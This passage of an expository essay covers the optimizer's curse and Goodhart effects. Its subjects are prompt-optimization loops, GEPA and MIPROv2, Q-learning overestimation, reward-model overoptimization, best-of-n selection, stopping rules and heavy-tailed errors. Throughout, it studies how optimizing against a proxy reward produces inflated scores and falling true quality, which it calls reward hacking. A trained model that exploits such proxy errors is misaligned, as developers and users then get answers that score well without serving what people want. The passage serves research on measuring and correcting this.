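In some exploratory runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 percentage points. It is therefore usually best to keep a decent instruction unchanged.

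### Two kinds of error

Hu and Tang's model of a single round is

measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error

The four rewrites share an error because the loop compares them all with the same current instruction on the same questions. If that instruction happens to do badly on those questions, all four rewrites look better than they are. Each rewrite also has its own error, because some questions happen to suit it.

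These errors can be large. The measured gain depends only on questions that one instruction gets right and the other gets wrong. In these experiments, that is typically about one question in ten, which gives the measured gain a standard error of about 8 percentage points with 16 questions and 2 with 256.

The shared error can't change which rewrite comes first, and on a fresh set of questions it averages zero. The expected overstatement of the best rewrite's gain therefore comes from the rewrites' own errors. If these have standard deviation *e*, and the rewrites' true gains have standard deviation *s*, it is

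1.03 × *e*²/√(*s*² + *e*²)

where 1.03 is the factor for the best of four. If *s* is 6 points and *e* is 8 points, the best rewrite will seem to be 10.3 points better than the average of the four, but will really be only 3.7 points better. The other 6.6 points are luck.

Accepting only rewrites with a positive measured gain makes the overstatement worse when most rewrites are harmful. Suppose the model writes a single rewrite that lowers accuracy by 8 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 8 points. The loop will accept the rewrite 16% of the time. When it does, the error averages 12.2 points, so the logged gain averages 4.2 points even though accuracy has fallen by 8.

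In the extreme case, all the rewrites are equally harmful and their measured scores differ only by chance. Suppose each rewrite lowers the true score by 4 points and there is no shared error. With 16 questions and an error of 8 points, at least one of the four rewrites will appear to be an improvement in 77% of rounds. The loop then loses an average of 3.1 points per round, although every change it accepts appears in the log as an improvement. With 256 questions and an error of 2 points, it accepts a rewrite in only 9% of rounds and loses an average of about 0.35 points per round.

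Hu and Tang call this regressional Goodhart. In its simplest version, a chooser who has to take one of the options still does best, on average, by taking the highest-scoring one. Here the loop can also keep the current version, which is better than any of the rewrites.

The Bayesian remedy is to accept a rewrite only if its posterior mean gain is positive. If the errors are independent and rewrites lower accuracy by *m* points on average, the measured gain must exceed *m* × *e*²/*s*². With *m* = 4, *s* = 6 and *e* = 8, the threshold is 7.1 points. The threshold rises without limit as the real differences between rewrites shrink, and if there were no real differences, the loop would never accept a change.

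### What the loops gained

Hu and Tang then ran a pre-registered study, writing down the design and hypotheses before the first run. They ran each method eight times on each of four combinations of model and task. They now drew the examples of mistakes from a separate pool, so that a larger selection set gave the loop better measurements but no extra hints.

These are the results for greedy acceptance. The real gain is the improvement in held-out accuracy over the starting instruction. The excess is the final score on the selection set minus held-out accuracy. Both are in percentage points.

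| Model and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Excess, 16 questions | Excess, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every row except Banking77 (p = 0.058).

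The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, though not on the other two tasks. Shrinkage generally can't recover the quality lost by using the smaller set, but the larger set takes 16 times as many evaluations.

The steady decline in the theoretical example did not clearly occur in these experiments. In the exploratory runs, loops on Banking77 with 16 questions lost an average of 5.4 points, but there were only three runs. In the pre-registered study, the loss was 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and four of the eight runs lost accuracy. Scores on the selection set still rose by 12.5 points, so the harm in these runs was mostly a false appearance of progress rather than a loss of accuracy.

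The same thing happened with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, when Hu and Tang started it from an already competent instruction. Over eight runs with 16 questions, the average reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77. The real changes were −1.5 and 0.2, both within the margin of error.

### Why reusing the questions matters

The starting instruction's score on the selection set is unbiased because nobody chose the instruction for its results there. After ten rounds, the loop has an instruction that it kept for doing well on these particular questions, and new rewrites build on it.

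*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the general problem. A test set gives a valid estimate of a model's accuracy because the model is independent of it. If an analyst tests a list of models fixed in advance, standard methods can account for picking the best. These methods no longer apply once the results of earlier tests influence which models the analyst tries next. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs, the model that wrote the instructions never saw the selection questions, but the scores on those questions determined which instruction it rewrote next, so it still received information about them.

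Reuse also has an effect that the single-round model omits. Suppose the current instruction's score is 10 points too high by luck on the selection set. A rewrite that is truly 5 points better but has no such luck will score 5 points lower, and the loop will reject it. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It makes greedy acceptance stricter than it looks, which protects the loop from harmful rewrites but may also keep out good ones.

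Their data fit this account, although they did not isolate the cause. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 questions, the average overstatement was 9.1 points, and the predicted average was 9.0. The agreement was much worse for individual combinations of model and task. For changes accepted later, after the loop had already replaced the starting instruction, the average was 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 predicted for fresh questions. These overstatements add up because each one raises the current instruction's score further above its real accuracy. By the second half of the runs, the total had reached 13.6 points.

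Drawing new questions every round, the apparent solution, gave worse results when Hu and Tang tried it on TREC with 64 questions, in three runs. The loops accepted twice as many changes as they did with reused questions, a larger share of them harmful, and gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This is weak evidence, but it makes sense if most rewrites are harmful and reusing questions had kept more of them from being accepted.

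Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse a test set safely. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a result on the training data with the result on the test set. If the two are close, it reports only that they agree. Otherwise, it returns the test result with added noise. Each query therefore reveals very little about the test set. Hu and Tang did not try Thresholdout.

### What the corrections achieved

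Hu and Tang first applied shrinkage to the best rewrite's lead over the average of its round. A loop can use its own records to calculate how much to shrink this lead. With 16 questions drawn from the selection sets of the exploratory runs, the average measured lead was 5.0 points above the average real lead, and shrinkage brought it to within 0.6 points of the real lead. This comparison is close to ideal for the method, because the shared error affects every rewrite equally and so cancels out.

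The correction worked less well on a loop's total gain. Across 151 runs with 16 questions, under several acceptance rules, the gain on the selection set was too high by an average of 10.8 points. Shrinking each accepted gain reduced the average error to 0.7 points, but large errors in opposite directions offset each other in that average. Under greedy acceptance, the average error for a given model and task ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 too high. Shrinkage removed too much on TREC, where the early gains were large and real, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K, because it could not correct the error that all the rewrites shared.

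Hu and Tang also used the Bayesian correction to decide which changes to accept, with a prior taken from separate pilot runs of the same model on the same task. In isolated decisions on 16 fresh questions, this rule beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, mainly because it accepted a change in 8% of cases instead of 44%. Over whole runs with 16 reused questions, it ended 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance on average (95% interval: 4.3 behind to 0.1 ahead). It did worst on GSM8K, where the prior came from a single pilot run.

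This is consistent with the theorem that posterior means remove the curse, because the theorem requires a posterior that accounts for everything that influenced the selection, and the rule treated each round's questions as if they were new. A rule that modelled the loop's whole history would be much more complicated and would still need a good prior.

Select-then-confirm did no better. It picks the best rewrite on half of the questions and accepts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half. With 16 questions it ended 1.6 points behind greedy acceptance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A conventional significance test was far too strict. It accepted only three changes in 16 runs on TREC, and missed 7.4 points of real gain with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

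*PACE* (2026) proposes a test that works like a series of bets. It starts with one unit of money and, on each question where the two instructions differ, bets half of what it has that the new one is right. It accepts the new instruction if the money reaches 20 units, which takes at least eight wins and rarely happens with 16 questions. The test limits the chance of a false acceptance for each candidate, not for the whole run. Even that guarantee holds only if the questions are fresh and the candidate was not picked as the best of several.

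Hu and Tang corrected the reported gain most reliably with the simplest method, which was to score the starting instruction and the latest one on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias and cut the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, compared with 10.7 for shrinkage alone. The check takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop uses to score its rewrites.

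An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average real gain in these runs, 6.2 points. Measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions. The audit questions must also not be used for selection. If a developer reruns the loop until the audit looks good, the audit becomes part of the selection.

### Prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang found the same problem in two existing prompt optimizers, programs that search for better instructions for a language model. GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to revise an instruction based on records of a system's attempts. If the new instruction beats its predecessor on a few training questions, GEPA scores it on a validation set and adds it to a pool. At the end, GEPA returns the instruction with the highest average score on that same validation set.

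Hu and Tang gave GEPA a budget of 1,000 evaluations and averaged the results over five runs. The claimed gain is the improvement on the validation set, and the real gain is the improvement on the 600 held-out questions.

| Task | Claimed, 16 questions | Real, 16 questions | Claimed, 256 questions | Real, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
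| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

With 16 validation questions, half of the claimed gain on TREC and nearly all of it on Banking77 was not real. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from one of its own best instructions, again with 16 questions, the claimed gain was 25.0 points on both tasks, but the real gain was 1.6 on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. Agrawal and colleagues measured their published gains on separate test sets, so these results don't discredit those gains.

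The larger validation set made the claimed gains much more accurate, but not the real gains larger. Scoring each instruction on 256 questions uses up the evaluation budget quickly. When Hu and Tang extended the TREC runs to 2,250 evaluations, GEPA collected 91 instructions using 16 questions for each, but only 9 using 256. The wider search apparently made up for the less accurate scores.

The other optimizer, MIPROv2, shows the effect of the measurements more directly because it writes its list of instructions before searching for the best one. The two versions Hu and Tang compared had almost identical lists. On TREC, the instruction picked with 256 questions gained 11.4 points, and the one picked with 16 gained 5.8. On Banking77, the measured gain with 16 questions was 5.0 points, but the instructions were really 1.6 points worse than the original.

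### From instructions to trained weights

These experiments changed only a model's instructions, not its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and the tasks had answers that a program could check. Hu and Tang did not study coding or long tasks involving tools, and they make no claim about systems that repeatedly improve their own ability to improve. They cite *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of methods that train a model's weights, as evidence that the evaluation itself can create apparent gains from self-training.

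Q-learning is an older example of the curse within training itself. Its estimate of an action's value includes the highest of its noisy estimates for the actions available next. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified the resulting overestimation as a prime source of failures, and the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it the optimizer's curse. The errors build up because each inflated estimate feeds into others. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt demonstrated the problem with roulette, where a player loses about 5 cents on average for every dollar bet. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning with one common learning schedule valued every bet at more than $20. His remedy, which selects an action with one set of estimates and values it with another, can underestimate instead, because the selected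 action may not be the best. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that any source of error can cause overestimation, even without random noise. In two Atari games with extreme overestimates, the program's scores fell once the overestimation set in. Their version of the remedy values the selected action with an older copy of the neural network, and it led to much better scores on several games. The two copies are not fully independent, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the bias as only partly corrected. Unlike the audit of a finished loop, which improved only the report, this correction also improved the choices, because Q-learning chooses actions by their learned values.

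## Training against a learned reward model

A program can check the answer to a school mathematics problem, but not whether a summary is helpful. For tasks like this, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human judgements. They show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train the reward model to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. In the standard version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

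1/(1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If response A scores one point higher than response B, people should prefer A 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, 95% of the time. The score then serves as a proxy for what people want.

Developers can use the score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, they draw *n* answers from the language model and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. This is like the firm's choice among *n* projects, and it doesn't change the language model. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model's weights in many small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Best-of-n is crude, but it can compete with reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, the best of 64 answers from WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web, beat the answers from a version trained with reinforcement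 learning.

### Measuring the amount of optimization

Researchers usually measure how far either method has moved the system from the original model using the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For each answer, they divide its new probability by its old one and take the natural logarithm. The divergence, measured in nats, is the average of these logarithms over the new system's answers. If a developer discards all but the top tenth of answers, each remaining answer becomes ten times as likely, so the divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats.

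For best-of-n, suppose that a fraction *u* of the original model's answers score below a given answer. Best-of-n makes that answer *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before, because the other *n* − 1 draws must all score lower. The logarithm of this ratio is log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u*, and log *u* averages −1/*n* for the winning answer. The divergence is therefore

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This formula gives 0.2 nats for two draws, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. It assumes that the same answer never comes up twice. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is in general only an upper bound. For example, if a model always gave the same answer, the actual divergence would be zero for any number of draws.

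### The gold model experiment

Asking people to judge every answer at every level of optimization would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized language models against each proxy and treated the gold model's scores as the answers' true quality.

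As optimization increased, the gold score first rose and then fell. Write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, and measure the gold score from the original model's average. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The coefficients *α* and *β* depend on the method and on the proxy. The best-of-n curve is a parabola with slope *α* − 2*βd*, so it peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, where the gold score is *α*²/4*β*. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives *α*/2*β* as the maximum score.) The gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, chosen only for illustration, the peak is at 4 nats, or about 150 draws, and the gain reaches zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws.

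Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. This is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so the same divergence in nats can have very different effects under the two methods.

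These curves are averages over many questions. On a single question, the gold score can fall and then rise again as the number of draws grows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among ten draws was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 draws it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 draws it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model is also an imperfect judge, and the experiment does not measure any gap between its scores and what people want, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work.

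### Why simple noise doesn't explain the fall

Gao and colleagues first consider regressional Goodhart. If the true reward and the independent noise in the proxy both follow bell curves, the shrinkage formula that the firm used for its projects gives the average true reward of answers with a given proxy score. They prove that the formula also holds approximately for other independent noise that stays within narrow limits.

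The formula keeps a positive fraction of each score's distance from the average, so the true reward should always rise with the proxy score. Suppose the true reward and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1. The answer with the highest proxy score will have an average true reward of about 2.3 if the developer draws 1,000 answers, and about 3.0 if the developer draws 60,000. The proxy scores will be twice as high as these true rewards, which will disappoint the developer, but drawing more answers will still increase the true reward.

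This also explains why the gold score rises roughly in proportion to *d* at first. The highest of *n* normally distributed scores is about √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the average, and log *n* is close to the KL divergence when *n* is large. If this kind of noise were the only problem, the gold curve would be nearly a straight line in *d*, but less steep than the proxy's. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the difference between the two initial slopes as the regressional part of the error. This noise doesn't explain the *β* term, which bends the curve downward, so they conclude that either the noise violates their assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect is involved.

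Gao and colleagues expect that extremal Goodhart is mainly responsible. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy would learn to reward length, and optimization would produce answers far longer than anyone wants. *β* fell smoothly as the proxies grew, which they take as a sign that larger proxies are more robust to unfamiliar answers.

This is plausible, but their data don't establish it. They did not compare the proxy's errors on familiar and unfamiliar answers. Best-of-n returns only answers that the original model could have given, so "unfamiliar" here must mean rare. Very rare answers may be unfamiliar enough, since the 90,000 training pairs contain at most 180,000 answers, of which about three would be in the top 1 in 60,000.

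Two small examples show what else could produce a rise and fall. The first comes from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A model gives one of three answers:

| Answer | Probability | Proxy score | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Second | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Third | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The proxy looks excellent on the model's ordinary output, where its score has a correlation of 0.88 with acceptability. Under best-of-n, average acceptability rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four, because the first answer usually beats the second. It then falls to 0.47 with 100 draws, because the third answer is selected whenever it is drawn. The proxy was wrong about the third answer from the start, but the developer hadn't drawn it often enough to notice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes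 the general point that a proxy can have large errors close to where optimization begins.

In the second example, every score is unbiased. Nine tenths of the answers are plain, with true rewards that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy measures them exactly. The rest are odd answers, all worth −1, which the proxy measures with noise of standard deviation 3. Drawing two answers and keeping the one with the higher score raises the average true reward from −0.1, the average for a single draw, to 0.4. But with very many draws, the top scorer is nearly always an odd answer with a lucky score, so the average falls toward −1. The example violates the assumption that the noise is independent of the answer's quality.

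If the noise were independent, the average true reward could never fall below the original model's average, whatever the noise's distribution, because for any amount of noise a better answer is at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. Independent noise with an unusual distribution could therefore explain a fall from the peak, but not a fall below the original model's average.

A reader of *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao's post summarizing the paper on the forum LessWrong, doubted that the kinds of Goodhart effect would separate so neatly into terms of a formula. The reply conceded most of this, saying that noise that satisfies the paper's assumptions can be separated cleanly but "the rest is a bit blurry".

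Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of collecting fresh human judgements and retraining the reward model *k* times during reinforcement learning. If *α* and *β* stay the same each time and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by *βd* log *k*. A developer can reduce the loss from the *β* term by retraining, but the part they attribute to regressional Goodhart remains.

### When rescaling the scores changes the choice

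Gao and colleagues also recalibrated their proxies, because labels that always favour the better answer don't show how much better it is. They did this after the experiments, and note that it "does not affect BoN [best-of-n] at all". Halving every score, or subtracting 5 from each, doesn't change which answer comes first. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is optimal for best-of-n, whatever scores it gives them.

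Shrinkage with one prior and one noise level is a rescaling of this kind, so here too it corrects the forecast without changing the choice. The corrected forecast still won't be right at every level of optimization. If a developer calculates the shrinkage factor from the best of ten answers, while the gold score is still rising, the same factor will predict further gains from the best of 10,000, even though the gold score may be falling by then.

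A more flexible correction could do better by estimating the average true reward at each proxy score. If that average declined at the highest proxy scores, the correction would favour an answer with a good but not extreme proxy score over the one with the highest. But the developer would need enough gold scores to make these estimates, including for the very rare answers with the highest proxy scores.

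Unequal uncertainty also changes the choice, as it did with the speculative project and the established one. In the example with plain and odd answers, suppose the developer can tell which answers are odd and knows what such answers are worth. Every odd answer then has a posterior mean of −1, however high its score, so the developer will keep the best plain answer, and more draws will continue to improve the result.

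Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tried something similar with real reward models. Their model gives each answer a range of plausible scores instead of a single one. They subtract a penalty that grows with the width of the range, so an answer with a score of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 can lose to one with 2.5 and 0.2. They used a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a proxy of 70 million, and 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. With the ordinary proxy, the gold score eventually fell as the number of draws increased, and the penalty considerably reduced this decline. Unlike shrinkage, which would raise the score of a below-average answer, the penalty only lowers scores. How well any such penalty works depends on whether the model gives wide ranges to the answers it scores wrongly.

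Reinforcement learning is different again, because there the size of the scores can matter. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the KL divergence times some weight *w*. In theory, the best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(score/*w*)

If two answers start out equally likely, their scores differ by 2, and *w* is 1, the better-scoring one becomes 7.4 times as likely as the other. Halving all the scores reduces this to 2.7 times, as doubling *w* would. Uniform shrinkage therefore makes the system optimize less. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that such a penalty can fail when the reward error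 is heavy-tailed.

A Bayesian treatment of the reward can raise it instead of shrinking it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) examines an approach that treats exp(score/*w*) as the probability that an answer is optimal, and averages this over the possible scores. The exponential gives extra weight to high scores, so uncertainty raises an answer's effective reward. If the belief about the score is a normal distribution with variance *v*, the effective reward is the average score plus *v*/(2*w*). An answer with an uncertain score would then beat one with a certain score and the same average. A developer who wants the highest expected reward should average the scores, not their exponentials.

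### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not find a simple formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a divergence budget of *K* nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

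The reasoning again involves picking the best of several normally distributed values. With a budget of *K* nats, a developer can pick the best of about exp(*K*) answers, which gains about √(2*K*) standard deviations. But the developer also has to know which answer is best. Ranking *m* answers by comparing every pair takes *m*(*m* − 1)/2 comparisons, so 300,000 comparisons are enough for only about 775 answers. Beyond some point, a larger budget doesn't help without more data, and adding data raises the gain slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons, 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by only 40%.

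In the proof, the proxy is the posterior mean of the true reward given the comparisons, under the correct prior. The expected true reward then equals the expected proxy reward, as it did for the firm that used posterior means. A larger divergence budget can't lower the best achievable proxy reward, so it can't lower the true reward either, and the curve levels off. In experiments, however, errors in trained reward models make the true reward fall after an initial rise, so these models are not posterior means of this kind.

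Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any number of draws. For the smallest proxy, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, a difference too small to favor either formula. The plain logarithm fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy, but the square root fitted significantly better for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. These results cover only the height of the peak, not the decline after it, and the judge was again a model.

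A developer who can't correct the proxy can still stop optimizing before the true reward falls. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe this fall as a case of the winner's curse and look for the best stopping point. They state a theorem that, as optimization increases under best-of-n and some similar methods, average true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once.

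The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for those in the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average true reward under best-of-n is then 0.61 with three draws, 0.05 with 45 and 0.99 with 5,000, so the curve changes direction twice. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

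Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and finds the setting at which the average true reward stops improving. For best-of-n, this setting is the number of answers drawn. They also apply it to soft best-of-n, which draws a fixed number of answers and picks one at random, favouring those with higher proxy scores. There, the setting is how strongly the choice favours higher scores.

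In one simulation, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy agree with the true reward except in the top 5% of its scores, where they reversed the relationship. From about 50 draws onward, the tuned soft version of best-of-n achieved roughly 10% more true reward than the ordinary version. They also trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 labelled pairs and tested them on 800 prompts, with 12,600 answers per prompt. Tuning found the peak in cases where the gold score rose and then fell. When the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting was to ignore the proxy and leave the original model unchanged.

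Unlike uniform shrinkage, limiting optimization changes the answers people receive, but it is not as good as repairing the flawed score. In the example with three answers, HedgeTune would stop at four draws, with an average acceptability of 0.84. A developer who knew that the third answer was bad could lower its score, keep drawing, and approach 0.90. A developer can use HedgeTune without knowing which answers are bad, but must have true scores for a sample. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these from a stronger reward model or a language model acting as judge, but then the stopping point depends on another proxy.

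## Measurement errors that are occasionally enormous

Independent errors could explain part of the fall in Gao and colleagues' gold scores if very large errors were common enough. This depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 6 is 290 times rarer than one above 5, and an error above 11 is 40,000 times rarer than one above 10. Under Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped, they are only 1.7 and 1.3 times rarer. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and light otherwise. An analyst who is usually off by a few percent but occasionally misplaces a decimal point makes errors that are roughly heavy-tailed.

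### When harder selection stops helping

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso return to the simple model of regressional Goodhart, in which the score is the true value plus an independent error and the chooser raises a threshold *t*. If the error's tail is light enough, the average true value of the remaining options grows without limit. The condition is that, as *t* grows,

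P(error > *t* + 1) / P(error > *t*) → 0

The true value must also have a finite average and no upper limit.

With a heavy tail, the average true value of the remaining options can return to the average of all the options, as if the chooser had not selected at all. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, and prove it under two conditions. The first is that the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. It means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, this is almost always because one of them is very large. The second is that large true values are much rarer than large errors. For some *p* > 1,

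*t*ᵖ × P(true value > *t*) / P(error > *t*) → 0

To see why, suppose the threshold is 10 and the error has the t distribution above. An option worth 0 needs an error above 10 to pass, while an option worth 2 needs an error above 8, which is 1.9 times as likely. If the threshold is 100, the option worth 2 is only 1.06 times as likely to pass as the option worth 0. As the threshold rises further, this advantage disappears, so the options that pass have the same mix of true values as the options that don't. An option could also pass because its true value is close to the threshold, but the second condition makes that much rarer than an error of the same size. It could also pass by combining a fairly large true value with a fairly large error, but with subexponential errors that is much rarer than a single enormous error.

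If the errors are normal with the same variance, the option worth 2 is about 500 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10 as the option worth 0, and this ratio grows as the threshold rises. Among the options that pass, those worth more than 6 will eventually far outnumber those worth less than 5. The same is true for any higher pair of values, so the average true value of the options that pass rises without limit.

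Exponential tails are the borderline case. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what happens when the true value has an upper limit, as when a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring of a vast number. With normal errors, that answer is almost certainly right. With t-distributed errors, it is right half the time, as a random answer would be. With Laplace errors of scale 1, which have exponential tails, a very high score is 2.7 times as likely to belong to a right answer as to a wrong one, so the chosen answer is right 73% of the time.

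"Catastrophic" is a strong word for these results, since the chooser ends up with an average option rather than a terrible one. In AI training, this would mean the optimization had achieved nothing.

### A score of 4 and a score of 10

Suppose that true values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and that errors have a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has a variance of 3. A chooser who knows both variances but assumes that the errors are normal will keep a quarter of each score. The correct posterior means are quite different:

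| Score | Correction assuming normal errors | Correct posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

The normal correction is almost exactly right for a score of 4 but six times too high for a score of 10. It is too low for small scores, because most t-distributed errors are closer to zero than normal errors with the same variance. A chooser who learned the correction from experience might do even worse on extreme scores, because about three quarters of all scores lie between −2 and 2, where keeping 45% of the score gives a good forecast. For a score of 10, the same rule predicts 4.5.

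A very high score is such weak evidence of a high true value because one large error explains the score better than a high value combined with a moderate error. For example, a score of 10 could come from a true value of 2.5 and an error of 7.5, or from a true value of 0 and an error of 10. If the errors were normal, the first combination would be about 65 times as likely as the second. With t-distributed errors, the second is 7.5 times as likely as the first.

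The chooser should therefore prefer the option that scores 4 to the one that scores 10, although both have the same prior and error distribution. Uniform shrinkage would rank them in the wrong order. This mistake would occur fairly often, because about one option in 900 scores above 10. A chooser who assumed normal errors would expect only one in 3.5 million.

Bayes' rule still works here if the chooser models the tail correctly. The forecasts will be right on average, and the chooser will pick an option that scores a little above 3, where the posterior mean peaks at about 1.0. More options can't raise the expected value above that peak. With 1,000 options, the chosen one would be worth 1.6 on average if the errors were normal with the same variance, and 3.2 with perfect information. The correction avoids the worst choices, but it can't recover the information lost to the large errors.

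The result reverses if the true values have the heavy tail and the errors are normal. Swapping the two distributions in the example raises the posterior mean for a score of 10 from 0.41 to 9.59. Meta's hybrid shrinkage relies on this kind of assumption. Whether a chooser should trust the highest scores most or least depends on whether the true values or the errors have the heavier tail.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

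A proxy with a heavy-tailed error can still correlate closely with the true value over all the options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied this correlation among only the top-scoring options. If true values and errors are both normal, the correlation falls toward zero extremely slowly as selection gets harder. If true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors are exponential, the correlation reaches zero at a certain level of selection and stays there. They call this case weak Goodhart, because selecting harder past that level neither helps nor does harm.

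With power-law errors, which have heavy tails, the correlation between score and true value can become negative among top scorers. They call this strong Goodhart, because harder selection then lowers the average true value. Suppose the density of the error falls as the fifth power of its size, and the chooser keeps options that score at least 10. Errors that exceed a high threshold then exceed it by a third of the threshold on average. An option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, so its average score when it passes is 13.3. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 9. Such errors average 12, so its average score when it passes is 13.0. Among the options that pass, the better ones therefore tend to have lower scores.

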